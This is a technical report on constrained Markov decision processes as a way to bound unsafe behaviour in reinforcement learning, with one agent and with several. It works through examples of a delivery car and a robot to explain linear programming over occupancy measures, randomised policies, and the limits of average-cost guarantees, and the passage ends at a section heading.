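# Safety as a bound on state-action frequencies, with one learning agent and with several

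## Markov decision processes, safety costs and games between learners

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to maximize reward while keeping one or more expected costs within set limits. Eitan Altman gave the model its standard treatment in a 1999 book, where a typical problem is to keep a queue's throughput high and its delay below a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, later adopted the model to express safety requirements. They assign a cost to each unsafe act and limit the cost the agent may accumulate over the long run.

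The theory behind such limits is strong for one agent in an environment with fixed rules. But a delivery car shares the road with other cars, whose software may also be learning. If an agent has learned to keep its unsafe behaviour below a set frequency, does that limit still hold when it acts among other agents that are still learning?

### One agent at a junction

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent's situation with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state is the information the agent needs when it chooses an action. For a delivery car that crosses the same junction on every trip, the state is whether the junction is clear or busy, and the actions are to cross at once or wait for a gap. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption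 that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

In most problems the action affects the next state. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the junction is busy on half of all trips, whatever the car did before. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each pair of state and action. Here the car earns 3 for a trip on which it crosses at once and 1 for a trip on which it waits.

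A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the car follows the same rule at its thousandth busy junction as at its first. A randomised policy gives each action a probability. The policy "cross if the junction is clear; if it is busy, cross at once with probability $p$ and otherwise wait" is both stationary and randomised. If $p=0$ or $p=1$, the policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in a given state.

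To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, the return. There are two common choices. The discounted return gives less weight to later rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that one can think of the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after the current step. The long-run average return weights all steps equally:

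$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A car that always crosses at once has an average return of 3 and, with $\gamma=0.9$, a discounted return of 30. Multiplying the discounted return by $1-\gamma$ rescales it to a single trip. For general $p$, the average return is $\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\,(3p+1-p)=2+p$. A car that maximizes only reward therefore sets $p=1$ and never waits.

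### A separate limit instead of a fine

Crossing a busy junction without waiting is risky, so it has a safety cost $c(s,a)$ of 1, and everything else has a safety cost of 0. The long-run average of this cost is the frequency of risky crossings, $p/2$. A budget is an upper limit on that average, and a policy is feasible if it keeps the average of every safety cost within its budget. With a budget of 0.1, or one risky crossing in ten trips, $p$ can be at most 0.2, and the car's best feasible return is 2.2.

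The best policy is now randomised. At a busy junction, the only deterministic choices are always to cross, which exceeds the budget, and always to wait, which earns only 2. Without a budget, randomisation is never needed, because every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that a limit can also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts. An agent that always starts in the left-hand state must stay there, while one that starts there three times out of four need only stay with probability two thirds. The post acknowledges that it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomisation in practice, since letting a die decide what an autonomous car does raises questions of accountability.

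Subtracting a fixed fine from the reward for each risky act may not keep a learning agent safe. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring safe learning, considers a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving becomes the better policy. OpenAI instead proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it.

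At the junction, a fixed fine $f$ for each risky crossing gives the car an average net return of $2+p(1-f/2)$. If the fine is below 2, the best choice is $p=1$, and the car takes the risk on half its trips, five times the budget. If the fine is above 2, the best choice is $p=0$, and the car gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 2, every value of $p$ gives the same return, so the car has no reason to choose 0.2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues more generally that even the ideal exchange rate between reward and cost can leave many policies tied, some of which may not solve the original problem. The post takes this as evidence against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", on which a single reward signal is enough to express any goal.

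There are also practical reasons to prefer a constraint to a penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer cannot tell before training what level of safety a given penalty will produce. They add that a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does nothing to ensure safety during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and finding a penalty that meets this requirement without overshooting takes seven full training runs.

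The argument by Ramirez and colleagues about accountability seems to matter most for safety. An outsider can check a stated limit, and raising it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties for soft preferences.

Designers who set a budget still need a good cost function, because an agent can stay within budget while doing any harm that the function leaves out. Ray and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

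### Several agents at the same junction

So far the other traffic has been a fixed part of the environment, with the junction busy half the time. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, includes the other drivers as agents. Shapley introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Littman applied it to reinforcement learning in 1994. At each step all $n$ agents choose their actions simultaneously. The next state then follows the probability $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ that may depend on everyone's actions. Safety costs and budgets carry over in the same way. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* describes each agent as facing its own MDP, linked to the others' MDPs through the rewards and transitions.

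In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. For example, two cars owned by one firm play a cooperative game if their common reward is the total number of parcels they deliver. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for training teams of agents under a joint safety limit, starts from a model of this type. The agents have one shared reward, one joint cost and one budget for each episode, but each agent picks its own action from its own observations.

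Cars from rival firms have separate rewards. This case is usually called a general-sum game, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as one where agents may have competing objectives. The extreme case is the zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. In a cooperative game, the best set of policies is clearly the one with the highest common return. With separate rewards, the policies that are best for one car may be bad for the other, so theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own.

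Agents can share a cost without sharing a reward. Rival cars have separate rewards, but whether they collide depends on what both of them do. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) calls a limit on such a cost a coupled constraint. Neither car can tell from its own policy alone whether it is within the limit.

### Four guarantees for a single agent

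When one agent acts in a finite environment whose rules are known and do not change, and some policy meets every budget, the theory offers four guarantees:

1. The feasible set is convex.
2. Linear programming can compute an optimal stationary policy.
3. Pricing the costs loses nothing.
4. A policy that was feasible when the designer computed it stays feasible.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, as it does in a disc but not in a crescent. Here the points are occupancy measures, the frequencies with which a policy produces each pair of state and action, rather than the policies themselves. If two driving policies both respect the budget, so does any blend of their frequencies. For example, the car with $p=0.1$, whose average cost is 0.05, lies halfway between the car that always waits at a busy junction and the car with $p=0.2$. Convexity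 also helps in finding a best policy. Because return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, a feasible point that no small change can improve is the best point overall.

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently, even with many unknowns. The linear program for the junction has one unknown, $p$, and maximises $2+p$ subject to $p/2\le 0.1$ and $0\le p\le 1$. Altman's general program has one unknown for each pair of state and action, and its solution can be converted into a stationary policy.

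Memory would not help either. A car that counted its trips and crossed at once on every fifth busy one would also earn 2.2. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, obtain a version of the result for total cost over unlimited time, under some technical conditions, so it does not depend on discounting or averaging.

We can replace the budget with a penalty for each unit of cost above it and an equal bonus for each unit below it. The penalty per unit is called the multiplier. With the right multiplier, the best value of the penalized problem equals the best return of any feasible policy. In the car example, a multiplier of 2 gives a penalized return of $2+p-2(p/2-0.1)=2.2$ for every $p$, which is also the best feasible policy's return. The guarantee covers this value but does not determine which of the tied policies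 a learner will end up with.

Replacing a constraint with a penalty can fail badly in nonconvex problems. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of choosing $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty proportional to $\sin x-\epsilon$, the penalized problem is minimized only at the ends of the range, whatever the size of the penalty, while the correct answer lies between them. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the smallest value of $\cos x$ that respects the limit is 0.8, but the best penalty gives a value of 0.4, which no permitted $x$ can reach. The difference is called a duality gap, and it is zero for a single agent in a CMDP.

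A policy that meets its cost budget will keep meeting it as long as the environment stays the same, because the same policy in the same environment produces the same state-action frequencies. This assumes that costs are calculated exactly; an agent that estimates them from limited data can be over budget from the start. Littman points out that the theory of MDPs assumes a stationary environment, and hence one with no other adaptive agents in it.

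Littman's experiments show how much a policy's results can change when only the opponent changes, though they measure wins rather than safety costs. The game was a simplified two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained one player with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an opponent that moved at random. The resulting policy won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent and 26.1% against a hand-written one. Littman then held the policy fixed and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won no games against that challenger.

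A safety cost can change in the same way. Suppose the delivery car keeps to $p=0.2$ while other cars learn to use the junction as a short cut, so that the junction is busy on four fifths of the delivery car's trips instead of half. Risky crossings now occur on $0.8\times 0.2$, or 16%, of its trips, which exceeds the 10% budget even though the car hasn't changed how it drives.

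## How a safety bound becomes a linear program

The delivery car's linear program had a single unknown because the junction was busy on half of all trips, whatever the car did. Usually an agent's actions in one state affect how often it visits the others. A robot that moves fast, for example, breaks down more often and spends more time on repairs. Altman's general program therefore includes equations that rule out frequencies no policy could produce.

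### From ordinary MDPs to Altman's book

The usual way to solve an MDP without budgets is dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. With a budget, the designer cannot choose the action in each state separately, because whether the robot can move fast in one state without exceeding the budget depends on how much damage it risks in all the others.

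Linear programming sets the frequencies for all states together. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, trace its use on MDPs to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s. Derman and Klein's 1965 paper *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* treats decision problems that end after a fixed or random number of steps, and shows that linear programming can handle many side constraints that would be difficult for dynamic programming.

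Derman's 1970 textbook has a chapter on state-action frequencies and constrained problems. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, regards that chapter as the starting point for the study of MDPs with additional constraints. He gives inventory management as a natural use, where a firm minimises its total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. Derman had left open the case where a system can settle into several separate groups of states. Kallenberg worked on this case with Arie Hordijk from the late 1970s, in a thesis that became the monograph *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983).

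*A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar, 1988) treats the problem more geometrically, as a search over the set of all achievable frequencies, and proves that this set is convex and compact even when there are infinitely many states. Compactness ensures that a best point exists under mild conditions on the costs. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brings this work together and covers finite and infinite state spaces; discounted, total and average costs; and the effect of approximating one problem by another.

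### Frequencies as the unknowns

For discounted problems, the occupancy measure of state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

If the process has probability $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step, $x(s,a)$ is the probability that its last step has the agent in state $s$ taking action $a$. For long-run averages, the definition is

$$x(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

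This limit exists for every stationary policy in a finite MDP. A policy whose rule for choosing actions keeps changing may have no limit, and in that case Kallenberg uses the limit points of the running averages.

Reward and cost are both linear in these unknowns. The average reward is

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

In the discounted case, the same sum gives the discounted return times $1-\gamma$. Replacing $r$ by a safety cost $c$ gives the long-run cost. Neither quantity is generally linear in the action probabilities, because changing them also changes how often the agent visits each state.

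With infinitely many states, even this step can fail. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, describe a process that moves to a new state at every step and incurs a cost of 1 each time. Its average cost is 1, but the long-run frequency of every state is 0, so the weighted sum is 0. They therefore add a condition, tightness, which keeps all but an arbitrarily small share of the frequency within a finite set of states. Finite problems satisfy it automatically.

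Not every list of non-negative numbers is a possible set of frequencies. If the robot is never damaged, it cannot spend a tenth of its time on repair. The flow-balance equations express this requirement. Take any state $s'$ in a discounted problem, and let $\mu(s')$ be the probability that the agent starts there. The first step contributes $(1-\gamma)\mu(s')$ to the frequency of $s'$. At any later step, the agent can be in $s'$ only if it was in some state $s$ one step earlier, took some action $a$, and moved to $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Adding up these routes, each one step later and so discounted once more, gives

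$$\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

For long-run averages the single first step has no weight in the limit. What remains is that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it:

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The average-cost program also needs an equation that makes the frequencies add up to 1. In the discounted program, the balance equations already imply this, because summing them over all states gives $X=(1-\gamma)+\gamma X$, where $X$ is the sum of the frequencies, so $X=1$.

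### The full program

Suppose there are $K$ safety costs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ with budgets $b_1,\dots,b_K$. For long-run averages, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\\
& \sum_{s,a}c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le b_k\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K,\\
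& x(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The discounted program uses the discounted balance equations instead. Its budgets are per step, so a designer who starts with a limit on total discounted cost must multiply it by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a limit of 1 becomes a budget of 0.1.

The solution is a table of frequencies, and the agent needs a policy. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives one:

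$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

This is the share of visits to $s$ on which the agent takes action $a$. If the total for a state is 0, the agent never visits it in the discounted problem, and the policy can assign any action there.

The remaining step is to check that the new policy produces the frequencies in the table. For discounted problems, *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a set of lecture notes on dynamic programming, gives the argument. Once the policy is fixed, the balance equations become one linear equation per state, with the state totals as unknowns. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. Both the totals in the table and the totals that the policy produces satisfy the equations, so they are equal.

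By the same argument, memory gives no advantage in the discounted case. A policy that depends on the whole history still has an occupancy measure that satisfies the balance equations. Dividing that measure by its state totals therefore gives a stationary policy with the same frequencies, and hence the same reward and costs.

The linear program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so a problem with a million states and ten actions has ten million unknowns. The designer must also know every transition probability. *Linear Programming Methods* describes the approach as impractical for large problems unless it is combined with approximation. The learning methods later in this report do not write the program out, but they still rely on its geometry.

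### A robot that can damage itself

For example, a robot can be in one of two states, normal or damaged. In the normal state it can move slowly, which earns 1 and causes no damage, or move fast, which earns 3 and damages the robot with probability 0.5. In the damaged state it spends one step on repair, earns nothing and returns to normal. The safety cost is 1 for each step in the damaged state and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1.

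Write $x_S$, $x_F$ and $x_R$ for the long-run frequencies of slow movement, fast movement and repair. The robot enters the damaged state after half of its fast moves, so the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & x_S+3x_F\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_R=\tfrac12 x_F,\\
& x_S+x_F+x_R=1,\\
& x_R\le 0.1,\qquad x_S,x_F,x_R\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The balance equation for the normal state is redundant because it reduces to the one for the damaged state. Substituting $x_F=2x_R$ and $x_S=1-3x_R$ turns the reward into $1+3x_R$. The reward increases with time in the damaged state because that time comes from moving fast more often, so the robot uses the whole budget.

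| Policy | Slow | Fast | Repair | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always slow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best within the budget | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Always fast | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The robot is in its normal state 90% of the time and moves fast 20% of the time, so in the normal state it should move fast with probability $0.2/0.9=2/9$. We can check this by following nine visits to the normal state. On average, the robot moves fast on two of them and breaks down once, which adds one repair step. The robot is therefore damaged for one step in ten, and its total reward over the ten steps is $7+6=13$.

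Working with the probability $p$ of moving fast gives the same answer but is less convenient, because the damaged share, $p/(2+p)$, and the average reward, $(2+4p)/(2+p)$, are not linear in $p$. At $p=0.5$, for example, the robot is damaged on 20% of steps, whereas averaging the "always slow" and "always fast" frequencies gives about 17%.

Discounting makes the starting state matter. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start in the normal state, the balance equation is $x_R=0.45x_F$. The robot can move fast with probability up to 20/81, or about 0.25, slightly more than before. If it starts damaged, the first step contributes 0.1 to $x_R$, which uses the whole budget, so the robot must never move fast.

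### Why the best policy randomises

The balance equations allow every point on the line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", the robot's only two deterministic policies. Without a budget, the best point is "always fast". With the budget, the segment ends three tenths of the way from "always slow" to "always fast", at $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$. No deterministic stationary policy produces these frequencies.

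Larger problems have the same structure. The frequencies that satisfy the balance equations form a many-sided solid, and in a discounted problem where the agent may start in any state, its corners correspond exactly to the deterministic policies. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner. Each budget makes a flat cut through the solid, and the best corner may then be a new one on the cut, which corresponds to a randomized policy. A designer who insists on a deterministic stationary policy for the robot has to choose "always slow" and gives up 0.3 of reward per step. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that in other problems the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

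The number of budgets limits how much randomisation is needed. At a corner, a linear program has no more positive unknowns than it has rows of equations and limits, not counting the non-negativity constraints. A discounted program with $n$ states and $K$ budgets has $n+K$ such rows. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive unknown, for the action taken there, which leaves at most $K$ others. The agent's policy at a corner therefore randomises in at most $K$ states.

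*Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves this bound for average costs, assuming that every deterministic policy leads the system into a single recurrent class, a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, extends the bound to infinite state spaces by showing that some optimal stationary policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one budget, so it randomises in one state.

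A designer can often use a schedule instead of randomising. The 1989 paper shows that with a single average-cost constraint, a "round-robin type" policy, which follows such a schedule, is also optimal. For example, the robot could move fast on exactly two of every nine visits to the normal state. Altman and Shwartz explain more generally why such schedules work. When there is one recurrent class and the frequencies are tight, the long-run average costs depend only on the long-run share of visits to each state on which the agent takes each action, so a randomised policy and a schedule with the same shares have the same costs.

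Borkar also suggests choosing a deterministic policy at random before the start, or alternating between deterministic policies over time. The robot could follow "always slow" for 70% of a long period and "always fast" for the other 30%, which again gives overall frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* that for total costs with $K$ constraints, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies is enough under mild conditions.

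Feinberg and Shwartz prove that, with discounting, some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. For the robot with $\gamma=0.9$ and a normal start, one such policy has the same discounted reward and cost as the stationary policy but takes all its risks in the first four steps. It moves fast whenever possible during the first three steps, moves fast with probability about 0.36 on the fourth if the robot is in its normal state, and always moves slowly after that.

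The problem is much harder to solve if the policy must be both stationary and deterministic. If policies can randomise, checking whether any of them meets the budgets is a linear problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently for a single budget and for well-conditioned problems with several. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that the same check is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a map of one-way roads into an MDP, with towns as states and roads as actions, and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its home town. Two limits on the discounted return force the agent to come home after exactly as many steps as there are towns. A deterministic policy can do this only by visiting every town once, and finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

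The linear program also requires the reward and all the costs to share one discount factor, because a single set of frequencies cannot describe quantities discounted at different rates. The post cites a 2000 result by Feinberg that checking feasibility becomes NP-hard when many constraints have different discount factors, even if the agent may randomise.

### Room to spare

The Slater condition requires some policy to keep every safety cost strictly below its budget. The robot example satisfies it because "always slow" has a cost of 0, which is 0.1 below the budget. The condition keeps the multipliers bounded and leaves a designer some room for error. Even without it, a finite linear program has a solution if at least one policy is feasible, and the multipliers still reproduce the best feasible value.

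The best policy is often exactly at its limit, so a small error can put it over. Suppose the true chance of damage from a fast move is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The robot that moves fast with probability 2/9 is then damaged on 11.8% of steps. A cautious designer could plan for 0.6, which lowers the probability of moving fast to 5/27, or about 0.19. If the chance turns out to be 0.5, the robot is damaged on 8.5% of steps and still earns 1.25. The designer can take this precaution because some policies are well inside the budget.

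The discounted robot that starts damaged has no such room. With $\gamma=0.9$, its only feasible policy is "always slow", which uses the entire budget. The program still has a solution, with a reward of 0.9 per step. But if $\gamma$ falls slightly, the first damaged step weighs more than 0.1 and no policy is feasible.

Several papers study when small changes in a problem lead to only small changes in its solution. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, give conditions under which the best value and policy are stable when costs, transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Zadorojniy and Shwartz, in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study changes in the constraints. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* obtains the average-cost solution as a limit of solutions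 to other problems and gives conditions for the best value to vary continuously with the discount factor. In the robot example, when the robot starts in its normal state, its best probability of moving fast is $2/(9\gamma)$ for $\gamma$ near 1, which approaches the average-cost answer of 2/9 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Room under the budget also helps an agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, if the agent may not exceed the budget at all. The best known guarantees then require a number of samples proportional to $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget. If the agent may exceed the budget by a small tolerance, the number of samples it needs does not depend on this margin.

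### Systems that can settle in more than one place

The average-cost program works as described if every policy has a single recurrent class. The robot meets this condition because it always returns to its normal state. Other systems can end up permanently in one of several sets of states, depending on where they start and what the agent does early on.

Kallenberg gives an example with three states. The agent moves from state 1 to either state 2 or state 3. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can never leave it. State 3 gives no reward, and the agent can stay there or move to state 2. The agent starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. The constraint is that the long-run frequency of state 2 must be between 1/4 and 1/2.

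A stationary policy that ever leaves state 3 has a fixed probability of leaving at each step, so it will almost surely leave eventually. The frequency of state 2 then becomes 1, twice the limit, so the agent must always stay in state 3. Its best remaining choice is to move from state 1 to state 2, which makes the frequency of state 2 and the reward both $3/16+1/4=7/16$.

A policy that can act differently on the first step than on later ones earns more reward. If the agent starts in state 3, it moves to state 2 with probability 1/9 on the first step and otherwise stays in state 3 forever. This adds $\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{16}$ and brings the reward to 1/2. Hordijk and Kallenberg, in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, show that with several recurrent classes the optimal policy is in general randomised and non-stationary.

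The simple program cannot handle this example because its balance equations do not depend on where the agent starts. An agent that stays in state 2 enters and leaves it equally often, so the equations hold for any frequency of state 2. The same is true of state 3. Suppose the designer caps the frequency of state 2 at 1/4, and the program returns 1/4 for state 2 and 3/4 for state 3. Dividing each state-action frequency by its state's total gives a policy that stays in states 2 and 3, but leaves the action in state 1 undefined because that state has frequency zero. If the designer then chooses to move from state 1 to state 2, the true frequency of state 2 is 7/16, well above the cap.

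Hordijk and Kallenberg repair the program with a second set of unknowns, $y(s,a)$, which account for the agent's movements before it settles. For every state $s'$ they add the equation

$$\sum_a x(s',a)+\sum_a y(s',a)-\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)=\mu(s').$$

This ties the long-run frequencies to the starting probabilities. The larger program always has the correct best value, but recovering a policy is harder. With the cap at 1/4, simple division turns one of its solutions into a policy that earns only 3/16, although moving from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/4 would earn the full 1/4. Kallenberg's general method writes the solution as a mixture of deterministic policies, then builds a policy whose action probabilities change over time. It requires the frequencies of every deterministic policy, and a system with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million such policies.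 Kallenberg calls the method unattractive for practical problems. It can also be hard to tell whether a system needs the method, because checking that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class is NP-complete.

Discounted problems avoid these complications because a stationary policy is always enough. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* proves this for countably many states and several recurrent classes. But a solution to the discounted problem can break the long-run average limit. In Kallenberg's example with the cap at 1/2 and $\gamma=0.99$, an optimal stationary policy leaves state 3 with probability of about 0.0013 at each step, which meets the discounted limit exactly. If the agent runs forever, though, it ends up in state 2 with certainty and breaks the average limit.

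Altman, Tidball and colleagues (2000) study how discounted solutions approach average-cost ones in systems of this kind, and show that the optimal values are continuous. In the example, the best value is 1/2 both for every $\gamma$ close to 1 and for the long-run average. But the limit of the optimal stationary policies is not optimal for the long-run average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, their probability of leaving state 3 shrinks to 0, and the policy that never leaves earns only 7/16.

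## What a bound on long-run frequency promises and what it leaves out

The linear program guarantees that a weighted average of safety costs stays within a budget. A delivery car can meet this limit without being safe today, on a particular street. The average runs over all the car's possible futures, trips and starting places, so it can be low even if the car does a lot of harm in some of them.

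### What an average can hide

The car with a budget of 0.1 makes one risky crossing in ten trips on average. If it treats every trip alike, it makes two or more in 26% of ten-trip periods. Over thousands of trips, the share of trips with a risky crossing settles near 10%, so this car's actual frequency approaches its expected frequency.

In other cases it never fades. The robot can also meet its budget in expectation by randomly picking one of its two deterministic policies before it starts, with a 30% chance of "always fast". In three runs out of ten, it is then damaged a third of the time for as long as it operates.

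If costs cannot be negative, the expected cost does constrain single runs, because the chance that a run costs more than $k$ times the expected amount is at most $1/k$. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof that the expectation alone guarantees little more than this. With an average cost of 1, for instance, a cost above 10 can still occur in just under one run in ten.

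A bound on a total also allows one very unsafe step. Suppose the safety cost is the car's speed above the legal limit, in km/h, with a budget of 1 per trip on average. A car that obeys the limit on 99 trips and exceeds it by 100 km/h on the next is within budget.

Discounting gives little weight to late harm. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 0.1 per step, an agent can behave safely for 22 steps and then incur a cost of 1 at every step forever. Its discounted cost is $0.9^{22}$, or about 0.098, which is within the budget, but its long-run average cost is 1. The long-run average has the opposite weakness. It gives no weight to any finite period, so a car could take every risk it meets in its first year and still satisfy a long-run limit.

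The bounded frequency is also an average over starting points. Suppose half the car's trips begin near a school and half near a warehouse. If the car makes a risky crossing on 20% of the school trips and none of the warehouse trips, the overall frequency is 10%. The warehouse trips lower the average without reducing the risk to children at the school.

The budget may also apply only to the finished policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many learning algorithms for CMDPs are safe only once they have converged. Their method keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability. It draws many plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. It has to start from a policy already known to be safe, with some margin, under every model the designer considers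 possible. The limit still applies to the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single training episode can exceed it.

### A plan the agent would abandon partway

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it later reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies.

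In Haviv's example, a process moves from its first state into one of two situations with equal probability. In one, the agent has no choices, earns nothing, and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other, $y$, the agent chooses between a cautious action that earns \$10 per step and a bolder one that earns \$20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

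For an agent at the start, taking the bolder action at $y$ would give a frequency of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$. This exceeds the limit of 0.125, so the optimal policy takes the cautious action at $y$. But an agent that began at $y$ under the same limit would take the bolder action, because its frequency would be only 0.1. An agent that arrives at $y$ therefore has a reason to drop its plan.

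Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the agent at $y$ no longer has the whole budget. If it reaches $y$ with probability $q$, and the frequency of bad states is $f$ when it does not, the limit that applies from $y$ onwards is

$$\frac{b-(1-q)f}{q}.$$

Here the unspent budget is $(0.125-0.5\times0.2)/0.5=0.05$, and only the cautious action stays within it. If the agent's state includes this unspent budget, arriving at $y$ with 0.05 left is a different state from starting there with 0.125, and the original plan is optimal in both.

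The discounted robot shows the same effect without a permanent split between situations. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a normal start, its best policy uses the full budget of 0.1. Once it is damaged, its expected discounted cost from that point is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$ per step, nearly twice the 0.1 allowed for a robot that starts damaged.

Chong and colleagues doubt that their reply would have satisfied Haviv. The agent at $y$ gives up \$10 per step to make up for bad states in a situation it already knows it will never enter. Their second example makes this look worse. A person who will probably not win the lottery wants the expected frequency of being broke to stay below 0.3. Without a win, the person saves and is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the formula gives the winner a limit of $(0.3-0.99\times0.2)/0.01=10.2$. No frequency can exceed 1, so the winner may squander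 everything without violating the bound.

Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which applies to the average along each run:

$$\Pr\left(\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\le b\right)=1.$$

The lottery winner can then no longer squander the money. In Haviv's example, though, no policy is feasible, because half of all runs end in the situation with a frequency of 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent can influence, with a separate limit on each outcome it can choose at $y$ and none on the situation it cannot avoid. The bolder action is then optimal whether the agent starts at $y$ or arrives there. This seems right as a rule for judging the agent, but it is less helpful to a designer who wants to know how often harm will occur, because it leaves out half the runs.

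### Limits on single runs

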